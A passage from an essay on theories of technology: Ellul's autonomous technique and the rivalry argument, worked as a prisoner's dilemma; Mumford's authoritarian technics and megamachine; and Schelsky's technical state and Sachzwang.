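The supersonic airliner Concorde is a better example for Ellul. Britain and France completed it at enormous expense despite poor commercial prospects, which fits his claim that people push projects to the end once they have begun. But the airlines retired it in 2003, and for the next twenty years no airliner flew as fast. Engineers still had the knowledge, so Ellul could say that technique had not gone backwards. The public had nevertheless lost a technical capability, which one would not expect from his first law.

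Ellul might answer that the true source of the problem is the growth of technique as a whole, which withdrawing one pesticide or aircraft does not affect. This is correct, but it makes the absence of feedback much less alarming, because a society that can stop the particular techniques that harm it may not need to stop technique in general.

In *The Technological Bluff* (1988), Ellul turned from the technological system to the beliefs that sustain it, above all the general expectation that technology will solve any problem. The bluff is to present technology as the only way forward, so that people do not look for other answers even when the dangers are plain.

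### An abstraction that acts

Ritzer's charge of reification applies to self-augmentation even more than to automatism. Ellul writes that technology "maps its own route" and tolerates no judgment from outside. But he also warns against treating technology as a self-sufficient entity, as though politics and society did not exist, and says elsewhere in the book that the system has no intention or objective.

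Some later theorists see less need for the warning. Adam Lovasz's *Niklas Luhmann and Jacques Ellul on the Autonomy of Technology* (2023) combines Ellul with the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who described society as a set of self-referential systems. Lovasz argues that technology is one such system, autonomous from both human beings and the rest of society.

One way to assess the charge is to replace "technique" with the people involved and check whether Ellul's claims still make sense. Self-augmentation holds up quite well. It becomes the claim that many people, each dealing with a problem left by someone else's solution, produce a result that none of them intended. This is no more mysterious than drivers causing a traffic jam.

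Restated in terms of people, the claim that technology accepts no outside judgment becomes the claim that engineers and officials refuse such judgment. Ellul says almost as much when he describes technicians as a group that defends technology because its income and prestige depend on it. But such a group can lose an argument or an election, and a reader who has been told only about "the system" may not think of opposing the group.

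Elwell's recent example of autonomous technique is the algorithm that selects what social media users see. It adapts to their behaviour without further instructions and often favours extreme material because this keeps them on the site. Elwell notes, however, that the algorithm is programmed to maximize clicks or time spent. The company that set this goal could change it, although it might lose advertising revenue.

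### Whether Ellul leaves any freedom

Ellul (1964) begins the last chapter of *The Technological Society* by calling it "vanity" to pretend that anyone can check or guide the technical world. Sentences like this explain why many readers considered him a fatalist. If nobody can guide technique, there seems to be little point in writing a book against it.

Ellul rejected the label in his foreword to the American edition. He said he was describing a collective tendency in which individuals' separate actions are not visible, and did not deny that individuals act freely. The distinction is sound, because a demographer can forecast the number of births even though couples decide for themselves whether to have children.

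In the same foreword, Ellul named three things that could make his forecast wrong. A general war might destroy technological society, God might intervene, or enough people might recognize the threat to their personal and spiritual life and decide to change that society's course. Readers could help bring about only the last. Ellul presented the book as an attempt to wake them, which would make no sense if he had thought the outcome certain.

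Ellul does not contradict this when he ridicules Charles Reich, who wrote *The Greening of America* (1970) and expected a new consciousness to free people from technology. He agrees with Reich that nothing can happen without consciousness, and his only objection is to the idea that a change of consciousness is enough. Ellul remarks that the engineers whose long hair and bell-bottoms delighted Reich were doing the same engineering as before.

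The reply answers the charge of strict fatalism against Ellul, but it doesn't justify the word "vanity". A demographer who forecasts a falling birth rate would need separate evidence about what happens when governments try family allowances before concluding that they are useless. Ellul needed the same kind of evidence about attempts to guide technology. He mostly relied on the claim that people who try to guide it already belong to the system, but so did Guichard when he stopped the housing estates.

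## Ellul on the state and rivalry between nations

In the chapters on the economy and the state in *The Technological Society*, Ellul argued that governments would not guide technique from outside, although they can pass laws, withhold money and close laboratories, because they had become the largest users of technique. Most of his argument concerned cost, efficiency and what citizens expect. In a few passages, however, he relied on what may be called the rivalry argument, that whoever declines an effective technique loses to those who adopt it, so refusal is not a real option. This could be true even if everyone involved disliked the technique.

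### How the state acquired private techniques

Governments have long had techniques for collecting taxes, keeping records, judging cases and fighting wars. According to Ellul, private individuals moved ahead of the state in the nineteenth century. Engineers built railways, and manufacturers improved their accounts and reorganized work, while many public offices kept to their old routines.

In Ellul's account, the state then became involved in technique for several reasons. A method that only a few people use can go unregulated, but once it affects everyone, somebody has to regulate it. Drivers need common traffic rules, and radio stations on the same frequency interfere with each other. Some techniques became too expensive for private investors, most of all nuclear research. Citizens also began to expect schooling, public health and protection against poverty, which the state could provide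 nationally only by using methods that others had already developed.

In Britain, private companies built most of the telephone network before the Post Office took over the largest of them in 1912. The United States regulated its telephone companies but left them privately owned in peacetime, so the need for some public control did not determine who would own the network. Ellul considered such differences secondary, because he expected all these arrangements to lead to the same result.

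Ellul was more concerned about who would restrain a technique once the state had it. The state can restrain a private railway company, but nobody can restrain the state in the same way. Public opinion won't do it either because, as Robert K. Merton puts it in his foreword to Ellul's book, the public too looks mainly to "performance". Ellul treats the state here as a single body, which it seldom is. For example, finance ministries refuse money to defence ministries, and courts overrule the police.

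### War

War removes many of the reasons a government might have for holding back. In peacetime a finance minister can reject an expensive project, and a railway's owners can go to court to keep their railway. A government that fears defeat will override both. It also puts one goal before all others, so Ellul's claims about automatic choice are most plausible in wartime.

The American government took over the railways in December 1917 and the telephone network the following summer. It also set up a propaganda office, the Committee on Public Information, which recruited journalists and advertising men and used the methods they had developed in private business. Elwell quotes the political scientist James Q. Wilson as saying that the number of American agencies and public employees grew slowly at first, then "increased explosively" in the First World War, the Depression and the Second World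 War.

War accelerated the growth of administration but was not its only cause. The Depression is on this list, and no enemy was forcing the government to expand then. Elwell also notes that charities, churches and campaign groups have grown into formal organizations. These groups may compete for donations, but they face no military threat.

Ellul, who had taken part in the French Resistance, published the article "Victoire d'Hitler?" ("Hitler's victory?") in the Protestant weekly *Réforme* in June 1945, a few weeks after Germany surrendered. He argued that the Allies had beaten Germany by adopting its methods, including total mobilization and an all-powerful state, and would find these hard to give up.

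### The expert's one reasonable solution

Ellul also served briefly in the city administration of Bordeaux after the Liberation. He later recalled how heavily the elected members depended on the heads of their offices.

Ellul describes how experts narrow a politician's options. When the politician asks them to study a problem, they collect information the politician cannot check, rule out unworkable solutions and compare the rest. Ellul thinks this usually leaves only one solution that a reasonable person could accept. The politician may still reject it, but only at considerable risk, since a technically unsound policy will probably fail and the politician will be responsible. Ellul concludes that "the politician no longer has any real choice".

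The point about responsibility is the best part of this argument, because it doesn't require the experts to be right. Suppose a minister believes that the experts' flood defences have a 60 per cent chance of working and that a scheme they rejected has a 65 per cent chance. She will get a week of bad press if the experts' scheme fails, but she will lose her post if she overrules them and the other scheme fails. She may well follow the experts against her own judgement. But the constraint then comes from how other people assign blame, and a parliament can change that, for instance by asking the experts to work out two schemes in full and openly leaving the choice to the minister.

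One of Ellul's illustrations is very weak. He repeats, with reservations, the writer Robert Jungk's story that a government computer in Washington had decided to recall General Douglas MacArthur from the Korean War. President Truman dismissed MacArthur in April 1951, after the general had publicly challenged his policy. Truman had to decide whether a general could be allowed to do that, and no computer could have calculated the answer.

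Politicians also overrule their experts. In October 1949 a committee of scientists under Robert Oppenheimer advised the US Atomic Energy Commission against an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. Truman ordered the work to proceed in January 1950. As the State Department official R. Gordon Arneson later told it, Truman asked whether the Russians could build such a bomb, heard that they could, and said that this left no choice. The remark fits Ellul's view that politicians have little real choice, but here the pressure came from a rival state rather than from the technicians, who had advised restraint.

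### Planning and capital

Ellul expected the economy to develop in a similar way. Advanced equipment is expensive, so it concentrates large amounts of capital in a few organizations. Such large investments are risky unless somebody coordinates them with the rest of the economy, so planning spreads from the firm to the nation. In Merton's summary, once technique has developed far enough "there is no effective alternative to planning". Ellul also doubted that a plan could remain voluntary, because it is only a forecast unless somebody punishes firms that ignore its targets.

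French planners after 1945 took a middle course, relying largely on consultation, cheap credit and subsidies. The larger forecast has held up poorly. The Soviet Union planned far more thoroughly than its Western rivals but fell behind them in computing and consumer goods, and most communist countries gave up central planning after 1989. If planning was a technique, competition between the two blocs worked against it.

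Ellul attached great importance to capital but refused to blame capitalism. "Capitalism did not create our world; the machine did," he wrote. He thought capital becomes concentrated because the equipment is expensive, and that a socialist state that wants the same equipment will need the same concentration, with officials in place of shareholders. He did not blame politicians either. In Merton's paraphrase, only the naive attribute the worldwide trend towards centralization to "the machinations of evil statesmen".

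Ellul's answer to Coriat, that technology had the same effects under communism, is weaker than it looks, because the capitalist and communist countries were also rivals. In 1931 Stalin defended his forced industrialization by saying that the Soviet Union was fifty or a hundred years behind the advanced countries and had ten years to catch up or be crushed. The two systems would have grown alike whether technique develops by its own logic or each state copied whatever might defeat it, so their likeness gives no reason to prefer either explanation.

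### What Ellul wrote about rivals

Ellul's clearest statement about rivalry comes in his discussion of automatism, well before the chapter on the state. He writes that a country, an individual or a system now faces only technical challenges, and that "only a technical force can be opposed to a technical force." He applies this to propaganda, against which he thinks culture, religion and education are useless: "Only propaganda can retort to propaganda." He relies on Serge Chakhotin, a Russian biologist who had campaigned against the Nazis in Germany, and adds that Hitler had made the same point in *Mein Kampf*. He then makes a general claim, which covers firms as well as nations, that possessing technique is "a matter of life or death for individuals and groups alike".

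Merton's foreword to Ellul is more explicit about nations. Merton writes that dictatorships gain power because they are best suited to using technique without scruple, and that this leaves democracies with fewer options. They must adopt some version of "centralized control and propaganda," "or they will fall behind." Ellul developed this idea in *Propaganda* (1962), arguing that a democracy in the Cold War could not leave propaganda to its opponents, although using it would damage the habits of mind on which democracy depends.

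Ellul's argument about policing, by contrast, concerns the most efficient way to reach a single goal. He held that improved police methods lead to the supervision of the entire population, and he insisted: "This is no perverse decision on the part of some party or government." The police want to be certain of catching criminals, and the surest way is to know what everybody is doing. Criminals with fast cars may force the police to buy faster ones, but the argument for supervising everyone would be the same in a country with no foreign enemies.

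Ellul devotes little of the book to rivalry between nations. He can explain why the state took over private techniques without it, since high costs and public expectations do not depend on rivalry. But he needs rivalry to explain why a society that sees the harm in a technique does not give it up. Automatism explains this only if nobody can reasonably prefer a less efficient method, whereas rivalry can keep people from adopting such a method even when they reasonably prefer it.

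### The rivalry argument in premises

Ellul never set out the argument formally. The following is a reconstruction.

1. Two states are in a conflict that neither can afford to lose.
2. A state that uses a certain technique has a large advantage over one that does not.
3. Only the same technique, or one like it, can offset this advantage.
4. Neither state can stop the other from adopting the technique or trust it to abstain.
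5. Each state therefore adopts the technique, whatever it thinks of it.

A technique does not always bring a large advantage. The United States was a stronger power than the Soviet Union, although, as John Wilkinson remarks in his translator's introduction to Ellul, the Soviets had turned even politics into a technique while the Americans still left it mostly to "amateurish bunglers".

The premise that only technique can offset technique is even more doubtful. During the Second World War, the BBC's German service won listeners partly by reporting British defeats truthfully, an approach very different from Goebbels's. Ellul could answer that truthful broadcasting is also propaganda, since he thought that good propaganda uses facts. But if any public reply counts as propaganda, the claim that only propaganda can answer propaganda has little content. Ellul had the same problem with the word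 "efficient".

It also matters whether adopting a technique means having it or using it. In the passage that Ellul cites from *Mein Kampf*, Hitler compared the political methods he had in mind to poison gas, which an opponent must learn to fight with gas. In the Second World War, the main European powers all held large stocks of gas, but none used it on a large scale in battle. Rivalry had led them to acquire the weapon, but fear of retaliation helped keep them from using it.

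### An example with two states

The following numerical example illustrates the reasoning, but it is also a reconstruction, not Ellul's own. Two states, North and South, are each deciding whether to set up a large propaganda service. The numbers are invented and represent how well each state does by its own standards, with higher numbers being better.

| | South abstains | South adopts |
|---|---|---|
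| North abstains | 3 each | North 0, South 4 |
| North adopts | North 4, South 0 | 1 each |

If South abstains, North gets 4 by adopting and 3 by abstaining. If South adopts, North gets 1 by adopting and 0 by abstaining. North therefore does better by adopting, whether or not South does, and South is in the same position. Both adopt and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had abstained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Nobody in it has to be confused or enthusiastic about technique, since a minister in North could agree with everything Ellul wrote about propaganda and still sign the order to adopt.

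An enforced penalty can make abstaining the better choice. If a state that adopts faces a penalty of *p*, adopting alone brings it 4 − *p*, compared with 3 for abstaining. Adopting when the other state has also adopted brings 1 − *p*, compared with 0. Abstaining is therefore better in both cases once *p* is greater than 1. The penalty must be larger if violations are hard to detect. If inspectors catch only one violation in four, the average penalty per violation is *p*/4, so *p* must be greater than 4.

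Sovereign states have no authority above them to impose such a penalty, but they may be able to punish each other if they face the same decision every year. Suppose each state abstains as long as the other does, and adopts permanently after the first breach. A state that breaks the arrangement gets 4 instead of 3 in the first year, a gain of 1, but 1 instead of 3 in every later year, a loss of 2. If it values each year at *d* times the year before, with *d* below 1, the later losses add up to 2*d*/(1 − *d*), which is more than the gain whenever *d* is greater than one third. Even a rather impatient government would therefore have reason to keep to the arrangement.

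This solution fails if the first breach settles the conflict, because a conquered state cannot retaliate the following year. Ellul seems to have such conflicts in mind when he writes of life or death. A surprise nuclear attack might be an example. Propaganda works more slowly and usually leaves the other side time to respond.

The result also depends on assigning 0 to a state that abstains alone. If that state had another defence and could keep 2, it would do better to go on abstaining after its rival adopted, since adopting would bring it only 1. Its rival's decision to adopt would then no longer force it to follow.

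### Efficiency and rivalry as causes

People who adopt techniques only because they are efficient will do so whether or not they have rivals. A farmer alone on an island would still want a sharper axe. If rivalry is the reason, adoption should slow when the rivalry ends. In the example, propaganda helps North only by giving it an advantage over South. When both states have it, the advantages cancel out and each state is 2 worse off than before. Without South, North would have no reason to use it.

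These explanations differ, even though rivalry often spreads efficient methods in business, where a firm with higher costs loses its customers. Rivalry rewards whatever defeats the rival, and that may leave everybody worse off by their own standards, as it does North and South. By contrast, an engineer who installs a better pump still benefits from it when every other engineer has installed one too.

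Ellul uses both explanations without separating them. His remark about technical force appears in a discussion of choice by calculation, as if being defeated by an enemy were the same as being persuaded by a measurement. He does something similar with nuclear weapons when he quotes the French politician Jacques Soustelle. In May 1960, three months after France's first test, Soustelle said of the atomic bomb, "Since it was possible, it was necessary." Ellul thought this applied to technical evolution in general.

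Possibility alone did not make the bomb necessary, however. Canada had taken part in the wartime bomb project and had reactors and experienced scientists, but it never built its own bomb. It could rely on American protection, whereas French leaders doubted that they could and also wanted their country to rank with the powers that already had the bomb. Soustelle's remark leaves out these other countries, but the French decision is hard to explain without them.

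One way to test whether rivalry drives a state's use of a technique is to look at what happens after the rivalry ends, though the results can be mixed. The American government closed the Committee on Public Information in 1919 and returned the railways to their owners in 1920, as one would expect if rivalry had driven these measures. In 1943, during the next war, it began to require employers to withhold income tax from wages, and it kept this system afterward because it was a convenient way to collect money. War had led the government to adopt both organized propaganda and tax withholding, but only the propaganda office depended on the war to continue. A technique can also survive for reasons that have little to do with efficiency, since many jobs and other services may depend on it by the time a rivalry ends. A decline in use after a rivalry is therefore fairly good evidence that rivalry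 was the cause, while continued use has several possible explanations.

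## Mumford on authoritarian technics and the megamachine

Lewis Mumford shared much of Ellul's alarm about modern technology, and he gave war an even larger role in its growth. But he thought people had built the technological order in pursuit of power and could still change it. He used "technics" to mean tools and machines together with the habits, aims and organization that go with them. By this definition, an army or a gang of labourers can count as a technology even without machines.

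Mumford's first major book on technology, *Technics and Civilization* (1934), was fairly hopeful. Coal and steam had crowded workers into smoky cities, and he expected electricity to allow cleaner industry in smaller, scattered units. By 1959, as Loeb recounts in *From Megatechnic Bribe to Megatechnic Blackmail*, Mumford was calling the book "something of a museum piece" and admitting he had been wrong to think faith in the machine was weakening. In the meantime, his son Geddes had died on the Italian front in 1944, and the United States had dropped the atomic bombs. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books nevertheless thought Mumford's message had changed less over the years than his audience had. That may be true of his values, but Mumford said his expectations had changed.

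### Two kinds of technics

Mumford (1964) argued in *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics* that two kinds of technology have existed side by side since the late Stone Age in the Near East. Democratic technics is small in scale and relies mainly on human skill and animal energy. It may include machines, as long as the craftsman or farmer using them stays in charge. Authoritarian technics is large, powerful and centrally controlled. Mumford dated it from around the fourth millennium BC, when kings began to force thousands of villagers to work on common projects.

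Mumford cites the textiles of Damascus and the pottery of fifth-century Athens as work not shaped by royal command. He contrasts them with the pyramids and, from his own time, nuclear bombs, space rockets and computers.

Authoritarian technics can do far more than scattered farms and workshops, but Mumford considered it unstable because a single break in the chain of command could halt everything. Farms and workshops rarely all fail together. Ancient rulers also had to leave them some freedom, because about 90 per cent of all labour went into agriculture, which was hard to direct from a capital. Even Rome allowed its provinces considerable autonomy once it had collected the taxes.

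Mumford used "democracy" to mean that final authority belongs to the whole community rather than to any part of it. He did not equate it with elections. He thought democracy was easiest to see in small groups whose members meet face to face, but he conceded that larger numbers of people also need more impersonal arrangements.

### A machine made of people

Mumford argued that kings invented a giant machine, made of people, long before anyone could have built one out of metal. *The First Megamachine* (1966) starts from a definition by the nineteenth-century German engineer Franz Reuleaux, in which a machine is roughly a combination of resistant parts, each with a special function, operating under human control to transmit motion and perform work. Mumford held that the workforce that built the pyramids met this definition, with human beings as the parts, and he called it the megamachine.

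Mumford's main evidence is the Great Pyramid. Each side of the base is about 755 feet long, and the sides differ by less than eight inches. According to Mumford, the builders managed this with levers, ramps and sledges. He put the workforce at 100,000 men and their combined power at 10,000 horsepower, which two or three modern diesel locomotives could supply.

The labourers were only part of the megamachine. Priests provided the astronomy for aligning the building and the religious authority that made the king's orders unquestionable. They kept their knowledge secret because people who could check it would have noticed the mistakes. Scribes and overseers formed a bureaucracy that passed orders down unaltered, which Mumford compared to the transmission gear of an engine. The megamachine depended on belief in the king and fell apart when that belief failed, like a defeated army.

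Mumford insisted that calling this a machine was not a play on words. But the figure of 100,000 workers comes from the Greek historian Herodotus, and archaeologists who have excavated the builders' settlement at Giza usually estimate 20,000 to 30,000. A smaller workforce could still have been a megamachine. A bigger problem for Mumford is his own report that work gangs left names such as "Vigorous Gang" on the stones. He thought these men would have felt at home on an assembly line, but a crew that signs its work seems to take some pride in it, which one would not expect of interchangeable parts. The megamachine may therefore describe what the rulers wanted better than the people who worked for them.

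### Its modern return

In Mumford's account, Western nations rebuilt the megamachine while getting rid of their kings. Governments reintroduced compulsory military service, and factory owners imposed a discipline as strict as the army's. Science since Galileo and Francis Bacon had left human feelings and purposes out of its description of nature, and physics eventually gave governments far more energy than any pharaoh had.

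In *The Myth of the Machine (Vol. II): The Pentagon of Power*, Mumford (1970) saw all the parts of the ancient megamachine in the wartime project to build the atomic bomb. The American president took the place of the king, and a secret group of scientists the place of the priests. The bureaucracy, the armed forces and industry grew enormously around them.

The ancient megamachine had depended on people who might disobey. Automation reduced this danger, and Mumford expected computers to reduce it further by letting rulers watch everyone. In 1970, when few people had ever used a computer, he called it "the Eye of the reinstated Sun God" (quoted in Loeb), from which eventually no action or conversation would be hidden. But Mumford thought the people who used computers could prevent this by keeping the final decision for themselves.

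Mumford was less careful with figures. He wrote that the American atomic energy programme had cost 35 billion dollars in twenty years, more than the country's military spending in the Second World War. The war had cost the United States about 300 billion dollars. His observation that military programmes now reached into universities and many civilian industries in peacetime was better supported.

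### The Pentagon and the Kremlin

*The Pentagon of Power* treats the American and Soviet systems as two versions of the megamachine. Stalin's version relied on terror and forced labour, as the pharaohs' had, while the American one mostly replaced punishments with rewards. Mumford nevertheless grouped the "priests of the Pentagon and the Kremlin" together, since both could kill millions by pressing a button.

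Mumford argued that a constant threat of war was the surest way to hold a megamachine together, because its components would otherwise act independently. He called the Cold War "that essential device for expanding the megamachine". On this view, planners on each side can point to the other side's weapons when they ask for more of their own.

This resembles the rivalry argument, in which a government arms against a real danger and would be glad to learn that its rival was weaker than it had feared. But Mumford adds that people at home would lose money and authority without the danger, so they may not welcome such news.

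The American response to the "missile gap" supports Mumford. In the late 1950s many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By September 1961 satellite photographs had shown that it had only a few, but the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. On the other hand, American military spending fell by more than a quarter in real terms in the decade after the Soviet Union collapsed. Planners who had been able to exaggerate the Soviet threat could not easily find another rival to replace it.

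### The bargain

Mumford argued in 1964 that people in a prosperous democracy accept such a system in their daily lives because it has adopted one democratic principle, that everyone should have a share of the goods. Fear of an enemy does not explain this acceptance. The system offers ordinary people food, medical care, fast transport and entertainment in quantities once available only to a few. Mumford called this offer a "magnificent bribe". In return, people must want only what the system provides and take everything it offers, in the quantities that suit the system, and he wrote that "once one opts for the system no further choice remains."

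Mumford did not deny that the goods were worth having. Taken literally, his last claim is false, since plenty of households buy a refrigerator and refuse a car. It is more plausible as a claim about what happens when many people accept the same offer. Suppose 200 people in a small town take the bus, and the company needs 120 passengers to cover its costs. One by one, passengers buy cars because a car suits them slightly better. When the eighty-first buys one, 119 are left and the company ends the service. Those 119 must buy cars or stay at home, although they preferred the bus.

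Loeb calls this later stage "megatechnic blackmail". People join a social network for what it offers, but they stay because they fear what they would lose by leaving. This usefully corrects Mumford, who said little about how one person's acceptance affects everyone else's choices.

The word "bribe" also suggests that somebody is paying for obedience. Nobody paid for it in the town with the bus, and Mumford wrote that no visible ruler gives the orders in the modern system. The word fits some government policies better. Loeb notes that Mumford saw the modest welfare programmes of the First World War period as a way to placate the masses.

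### Where Mumford parts from Ellul

Ellul considered technique autonomous, whereas Mumford (1967), in *The Myth of the Machine (Vol. I)*, treated this kind of inevitability as a myth that sustains the megamachine. The myth is that the machine is "absolutely irresistible" and will benefit everyone who does not oppose it. People who believe this have no reason to resist, so their belief helps make it true. Mumford thought the people in control believed it too.

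Mumford also located the trouble differently from Ellul, who started with the search for the most efficient method, whereas Mumford asked what the method was for. He admired the organization that built the Great Pyramid but considered the result, a tomb for one man, an utterly sterile use of labour. Efficiency can guide an engineer in building a pyramid, but it gives nobody a reason to want one. Mumford quoted Captain Ahab in *Moby-Dick*: "All of my means and methods are sane: my purpose is mad."

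Mumford sometimes comes close to Ellul. In the 1964 essay he writes that authority now lies "in the system itself" and that even the technical elite is trapped in it. This is hard to reconcile with his faith in human choice, unless he means that each member of the elite is replaceable and that only many of them acting together could change anything.

He did believe they could, and he called his essay a warning rather than a prediction. He wanted people to accept fewer goods in exchange for more control over their work and surroundings. Planners could redesign cities for walkers, and hospitals could give mothers back the initiative in childbirth. People could spend the leisure machines had given them on skilled work that mass production cannot do.

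Swer (2004), in *Technics and (para)praxis*, classes Mumford as a voluntarist, someone who thinks that the human mind drives technology, rather than a determinist. Swer reads him as saying that people must first stop believing in the mechanical picture of the world, or they will repeat its patterns in whatever they build next. Mumford recommended "quiet acts of mental and physical withdrawal", which several critics found naive. The historian Rosalind Williams replied that the systems are real even though the myths may be illusions. Robert Casillo asked where anyone could withdraw to, now that the megamachine is everywhere. Swer answers that Mumford meant withdrawal only as the first step, after which people would have to agree on a better way of life and rebuild their surroundings to suit it.

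Williams is right about physical systems, since someone who loses faith in the power grid still needs light. But an organization made of people can collapse when they stop believing in it. In October 1989 the East German state still had its police and weapons when huge crowds marched through Leipzig, but officials did not use force, and within a year the state no longer existed. Its collapse resembles Mumford's account of the pharaohs, although it also helped that Moscow had made clear it would not send in troops. Many East Germans also wanted the goods that Mumford had called a bribe, which suggests that people give up a system based on fear more readily than one that makes them comfortable.

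### Human nature and the pursuit of power

Winner objects to the foundations of Mumford's theory. Mumford blamed the loss of craft traditions in the West on flaws in human character, namely "cupidity, power-hunger, overweening pride, and indifference to the future". He also argued that human beings are not essentially toolmakers, because ritual and symbols mattered to them before complicated tools did. If he is right, people can limit their technology without betraying their nature.

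Winner considers such claims "almost entirely speculative" because stone tools and cave paintings are too fragmentary to show what early humans were essentially like. He adds that many peoples have lived without any desire for unlimited technical power.

Mumford could accept this last point, since he thought that human beings could develop in many ways and that the hunger for power was only one possibility. But then the flaw does not explain very much, because if greed and pride exist everywhere and megamachines only in some places, the cause must lie in whatever distinguishes those places. Mumford suggests one such cause in his 1967 volume: the officials who stored and distributed grain in Egypt and Sumer could control the whole population. This explanation doesn't depend on a theory of human nature, and historians can test it.

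The literary scholar Leo Marx, whom Swer cites, made the related complaint that Mumford never adequately explained how the megamachine passed from the minds of ancient Egyptians to those of modern Europeans. Swer suggests that it might have survived in what the psychologist Carl Jung called the collective unconscious. A simpler answer is that it did not have to be passed on. Mumford lists Peru among the places where kings assembled such machines, and the Incas had no contact with Egypt. Rulers who want great works and control the food supply may well arrive at the same kind of organization independently.

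### Hard cases for the division

Winner also remarks that Mumford basically treats the choice between large and small technics as one between evil and good. This assumes that people lose control in large systems and keep it in small ones, but size and control are separate questions, as a table shows.

| | Its users direct it | Others direct it |
|---|---|---|
| Small | A potter's own workshop | A workshop that uses slaves |
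| Large | A power grid owned by self-governing towns | The workforce that built the pyramids |

Mumford's two categories cover only the potter's own workshop and the pyramids. Even one of his favourite examples is doubtful, because historians think slaves worked in some Athenian potteries.

The personal computer is also hard to classify. It is small and its user directs it, but it comes from huge factories and usually depends on a worldwide network. Loeb thinks Mumford would have regarded it as another bribe, a gadget that only seems democratic. This is plausible for a phone that constantly sends data to its manufacturer, but less so for a computer that its owner can use offline and reprogram. If every small device that people enjoy is a bribe, no device could be evidence against the theory.

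Brosnahan (2025), in *Totalitarian Technics*, applies Mumford's division to AI scribes, software that records and summarizes medical consultations. He fears that they will reduce doctors to operators of a system. But he grants that much depends on whether doctors can spend the time saved on their patients or have to take on more patients, which is up to whoever sets the timetable.

Self-governing towns that share a power grid are the hardest case for Mumford. In Nebraska, publicly owned utilities and cooperatives supply practically all the electricity, and customers elect many of the boards. A board can set prices or decide to replace a coal plant with a wind farm. But the power lines are part of a much larger network, in which all the generators must run at the same frequency and operators must match supply to demand from moment to moment. Towns on the network cannot vote to do without this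 coordination. The arrangement largely satisfies Mumford's definition of democracy, since the community has the final say over many important matters, but it is nothing like the small-scale production he called democratic technics.

Mumford could reply that he wanted to cut large systems back until they left room for "human alternatives", not abolish them. Whether a system leaves such room is a better test than its size, though it turns his sharp division into a matter of degree. A town that can run on its own generators for a week can negotiate with the power network's operators, while one that would lose power within the hour has to accept their terms, even if its citizens elected the board that signs the contract.

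## Schelsky's technical state and Habermas's reply

Mumford believed that communities could still shrink their large systems. Helmut Schelsky doubted that a modern state could do so, although he saw no tyrant or secret elite at work. He gave his reasons on 15 March 1961 in *Der Mensch in der wissenschaftlichen Zivilisation* ("Man in Scientific Civilization"), a lecture to a research association in North Rhine-Westphalia. He was mainly interested in the place of human beings in an industrial world and discussed the state only as an illustration. But according to Haring's *Herrschaft der Experten oder Herrschaft des Sachzwangs?* (2010), the illustration gave new impetus to a German debate about technocracy that lasted until the early 1970s.

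### The technical state

The technical state is Schelsky's model of a state in which technical necessity replaces political decision. His argument has five steps.

1. People now live in a world that they have built themselves.
2. This world has requirements of its own, because every technical success causes problems that need further technical solutions.
3. The state has to meet these requirements with the most effective means available.
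4. As science advances, it comes closer to finding a single best means for each task.
5. Technical necessity therefore takes the place of political norms and of the popular will.

Schelsky started from the philosopher Arnold Gehlen's idea that humans are deficient animals who make up for their weak organs with tools. Schelsky thought technology had since become a way of thinking. Modern technicians break an object or activity down into elements that do not occur separately in nature, then recombine them in whatever way works best. In his view, people now treat everything this way, including organizations and the human mind.

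In Haring's account, Schelsky described a cycle much like Ellul's self-augmentation, in which people keep meeting demands they created themselves. Since nobody can foresee what problems the next invention will cause, long-term planning becomes impossible and people can only react.

In such a state the politician is an analyst and planner. Schelsky wrote that nobody "rules" there any more, and that there is only an apparatus that people have to operate properly. The government administers what is necessary, parliament checks that the government has its facts right, and the people become an object of the state's techniques. Elections and parties may continue as "empty shells", useful mainly for persuading citizens to accept unavoidable measures. Democracy loses its classical substance without anyone attacking it.

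Schelsky did not claim that West Germany had reached this point. He called it a "state of interest groups", in which lobbies got in the way of sensible solutions. Ministers could also still choose between contradictory expert reports. He thought they had this choice because science had not yet found the best solution, so he expected the choice to shrink as knowledge improved.

That expectation is sound only if the experts disagree about facts alone. Two consultants who agreed on every figure for the factory's methods A, B and C could still recommend different methods if they weighed injuries differently.

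### Sachgesetzlichkeit and Sachzwang

The argument relies heavily on two German words. *Sachgesetzlichkeit*, from *Sache* (a thing or matter) and *Gesetzlichkeit* (lawfulness), means a regularity inherent in the matter itself. A *Sachzwang* is a constraint said to come from the facts of the matter rather than from anyone's will.

Suppose engineers find that a dam will overflow and flood a village about once in fifty years. This is a Sachgesetzlichkeit, and no vote can change it. The mayor then says the village has to raise the dam, and presents this as a Sachzwang. But her conclusion also depends on wanting to keep the village dry where it is. The villagers could move uphill, or insure their houses and accept a flood about twice a century.

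People often leave out the aim because it seems too obvious, so the conclusion seems to follow from the engineers' measurements alone. The political scientist Martin Greiffenhagen, whom Haring cites, argued that people recognize a decision as objectively required only in a "homogeneous social space", where they share the same values. He thought such a space hardly ever exists in modern societies.

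This is probably too sweeping. Almost everyone wants drinking water free of cholera, so Schelsky's model describes a municipal waterworks fairly well. It fits much less well when a town has to decide whether farmers or households should get less water in a drought.

### Ellul, the experts and rival states

Schelsky adopted Ellul's broad concept of technique and his belief that the search for efficiency ends in one best method. Ellul's remark that the politician no longer has any real choice could summarize Schelsky's technical state.

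Unlike Ellul, Schelsky did not regard technology as autonomous. He insisted that it is a human product and that people therefore submit to constraints of their own making. For this reason, Haring objects to summaries that say Schelsky predicted the rule of an autonomous technology. Schelsky also presented his model as a description, whereas Ellul was openly trying to alarm his readers. Haring doubts that the model was only a description, because Schelsky was judging politics by its efficiency when he complained about lobbies.

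Earlier technocrats had wanted experts to govern. The French social theorist Henri de Saint-Simon (1760–1825) asked his readers to imagine that France suddenly lost either its highest dignitaries or its leading scientists, engineers and craftsmen. He thought the country would easily get over the loss of the dignitaries but would need a generation to replace the others. The American economist Thorstein Veblen proposed a "soviet of technicians" in 1921. Lübbe (1998), in *Technokratie. Politische und wirtschaftliche Schicksale einer philosophischen Idee*, begins the story with Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis*, where public statues honour inventors instead of armed rulers.

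In Schelsky's model the experts do not govern either. In an article on managers, Schelsky (1950) traced the growth of bureaucracy to the division of labour and to complicated scientific methods, which give specialists a peculiarly matter-of-fact attitude to everything. By 1961 he thought even the specialists were only operating the apparatus. This makes his thesis more radical than Veblen's and harder to oppose, since citizens can vote against a council of engineers but cannot vote against a technical necessity.

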